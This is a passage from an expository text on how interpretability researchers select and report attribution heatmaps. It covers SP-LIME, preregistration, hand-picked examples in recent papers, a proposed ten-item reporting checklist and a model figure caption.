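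Checking every possible set would take too long for a large collection, so SP-LIME adds one input at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on people with no expertise in machine learning. Participants saw explanations for six posts from the newsgroup classifier and from a version trained on cleaned-up data, which did better on web pages but worse on the original test posts. They then chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75% chose correctly when the posts were random, and more did so when SP-LIME had selected them. In another experiment, participants marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. Retraining without those words improved the classifier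 more when SP-LIME had selected the posts.

The survey's main objection is the amount of computation, because SP-LIME needs an explanation for every input, including those it doesn't select. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took just under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by one text classifier. At that speed, explaining 10,000 texts would take about eight hours.

A varied set exaggerates rare patterns, which is a more serious problem for readers. "Charming" appears in one of the five explanations above, but in one of the two that SP-LIME selects. Such a set is useful for finding bugs but unreliable for estimating how often a pattern occurs.

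### Publishing everything and deciding in advance

An author can also publish all the heatmaps. For text this takes little storage, since six methods applied to 1,000 reviews of 200 words produce only 1.2 million numbers. Few people will look through 6,000 heatmaps, so the paper still needs printed examples, but a sceptical reader can check whether the printed ones are typical.

An interactive tool lets readers choose the inputs themselves, so the developers' choice of examples matters much less. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents one in which users enter a prompt and get a heatmap of the model's answer, computed with one of three attribution methods. Users can still cherry-pick, for instance by trying prompts until a heatmap matches what they already believed. The tool also uses another language model to describe each heatmap in prose, which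 might make a poor heatmap more convincing, although the developers do check these descriptions for faithfulness.

These rules work best if the author commits to one before seeing any results. Otherwise the author can try a random draw, a stratified draw and a ranking, and keep whichever gives the best figure. If the fixed rule produces an awkward figure, for example by selecting a two-page review, the author can add a second figure and label it as chosen by hand.

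Researchers can make such a commitment public through preregistration, which means filing a dated plan before the analysis. *Lie to Me* states that its study was not preregistered. Lindsey and colleagues say they didn't formally preregister their hypotheses, but they labeled and grouped the model's features before measuring the effects of changing them. This kept them from adjusting the labels to fit the results.

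### Examples chosen by hand

Some recent papers disclose that the researchers chose the examples themselves. In the caption to their heatmaps of two rock grains, Wood and colleagues state that they took the examples from an earlier analysis, that the model had classified both grains correctly, and that neither was among the 30 used to test the heatmaps. The model classified only 62.3% of all grains correctly, so readers can tell that the figure leaves out the misclassified grains, which are more than a third of the total, but not why Wood and colleagues chose these two.

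The appendix to *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces its additional examples as "a selection" that shows "consistent visual improvements", but it does not give the rule for selecting them. Examples chosen to show consistency are poor evidence that the improvements are consistent.

Lindsey and colleagues provide the most useful disclosure. They draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps from a prompt to the model's answer, after partly replacing the model with a more interpretable approximation. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and they describe the published examples as success cases and a biased sample. Readers therefore know that the graphs fell short on about three prompts for every success.

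That quarter can't be compared with hit rates for other methods, because Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely, and they judged for themselves which graphs were "satisfying". They also don't report how often graphs of a network with random settings would have satisfied them. Their best evidence comes from changing the model's features. For example, when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin as the state capital.

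A success rate can also reflect both failures of the tool and real differences in the model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tool may have missed the plan, so the result doesn't show that the model plans half of its rhymes.

The case studies come with interactive versions of their graphs, which let readers examine each published case in much more depth but can't make up for the missing prompts.

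### The ten-item checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a reporting checklist for studies that use attribution scores. Its ten items cover:

1. the model, the output and the input being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the scores were changed for display
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling strategy
6. the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
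7. approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
8. at least one sanity check, such as randomising the model
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the study

The second item would solve many of the problems with colours. It covers whether the scores are signed or absolute, and whether the author normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded or recoloured them. A reader with this information could usually redraw the figure from the original scores.

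But no item covers how the author chose the inputs. The first requires the author to state the input but not the reason for using it. The seeds in the seventh are for calculating the scores, so an author could publish them and still pick the sentences by hand. Sarpong and Commey give two examples of reports that follow the checklist. One describes integrated gradients for an image classifier, including the 200 steps and the amount of blur in the baseline, but doesn't explain how anyone would select images for a figure.

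An author could satisfy all ten items on Sarpong and Commey's checklist and still print only the best three heatmaps out of fifty, because no item covers how examples are chosen. This omission makes sense because the checklist is partly meant to let another researcher reproduce an attribution from the same inputs and model. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Under an eleventh item, authors could report which inputs were eligible, how many heatmaps they looked at, what rule they used to select the printed ones, and when they fixed that rule.

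### A caption with the missing information

For an imaginary study of film reviews, a caption that answers these questions might read:

> These heatmaps show three negative film reviews. Red words raise the model's score for "negative" and blue words lower it. We used integrated gradients with 200 steps and a padding baseline, added up the scores of each word's pieces, and used one colour scale for all three reviews. With seed 7, we drew 100 reviews from the 5,000 negative reviews in the test set, including those the model got wrong. We counted a review as a hit if two people who had not seen the heatmap both marked its highest-scoring word as expressing dislike. We show the first two hits and the first miss drawn. We found 62 hits (95% interval 52–71%), compared with 58 for a list of emotional words and 30 for random words. We chose this attribution method after comparing three on 40 training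 reviews, then fixed these rules before computing any scores on the test set. All 100 heatmaps, and the 120 from the comparison, are online.

This is long for a caption, and some of the technical details could move to an appendix. The number of reviews and the selection rule should stay with the figure, because people often copy figures into slides without the surrounding text. The result for the list of emotional words should also stay, so that readers know the heatmaps barely beat a method that ignores the model.

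A figure can mislead even when every sentence in its caption is true, if the author made other attempts and didn't mention them. Suppose the method's true hit rate is only 50%. A random sample of 100 reviews would then produce 62 or more hits about 1% of the time. If the author drew 50 such samples and reported the best one, the chance of it having at least 62 hits would be about 41%.

Readers who have the model and the code can detect this trick by drawing a new sample, which would contain about 50 hits on average. But they couldn't tell that the author had tried ten definitions of a hit, or had dropped four other models on which the method failed. As Hinns and colleagues found for counterfactual explanations, someone who sees only the final explanations often can't detect the selection behind them.

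A preregistered plan narrows the author's choices, but its filing date doesn't prove that the plan came before the analysis. A more reliable test is for another group to apply the plan's rule to reviews written after that date.
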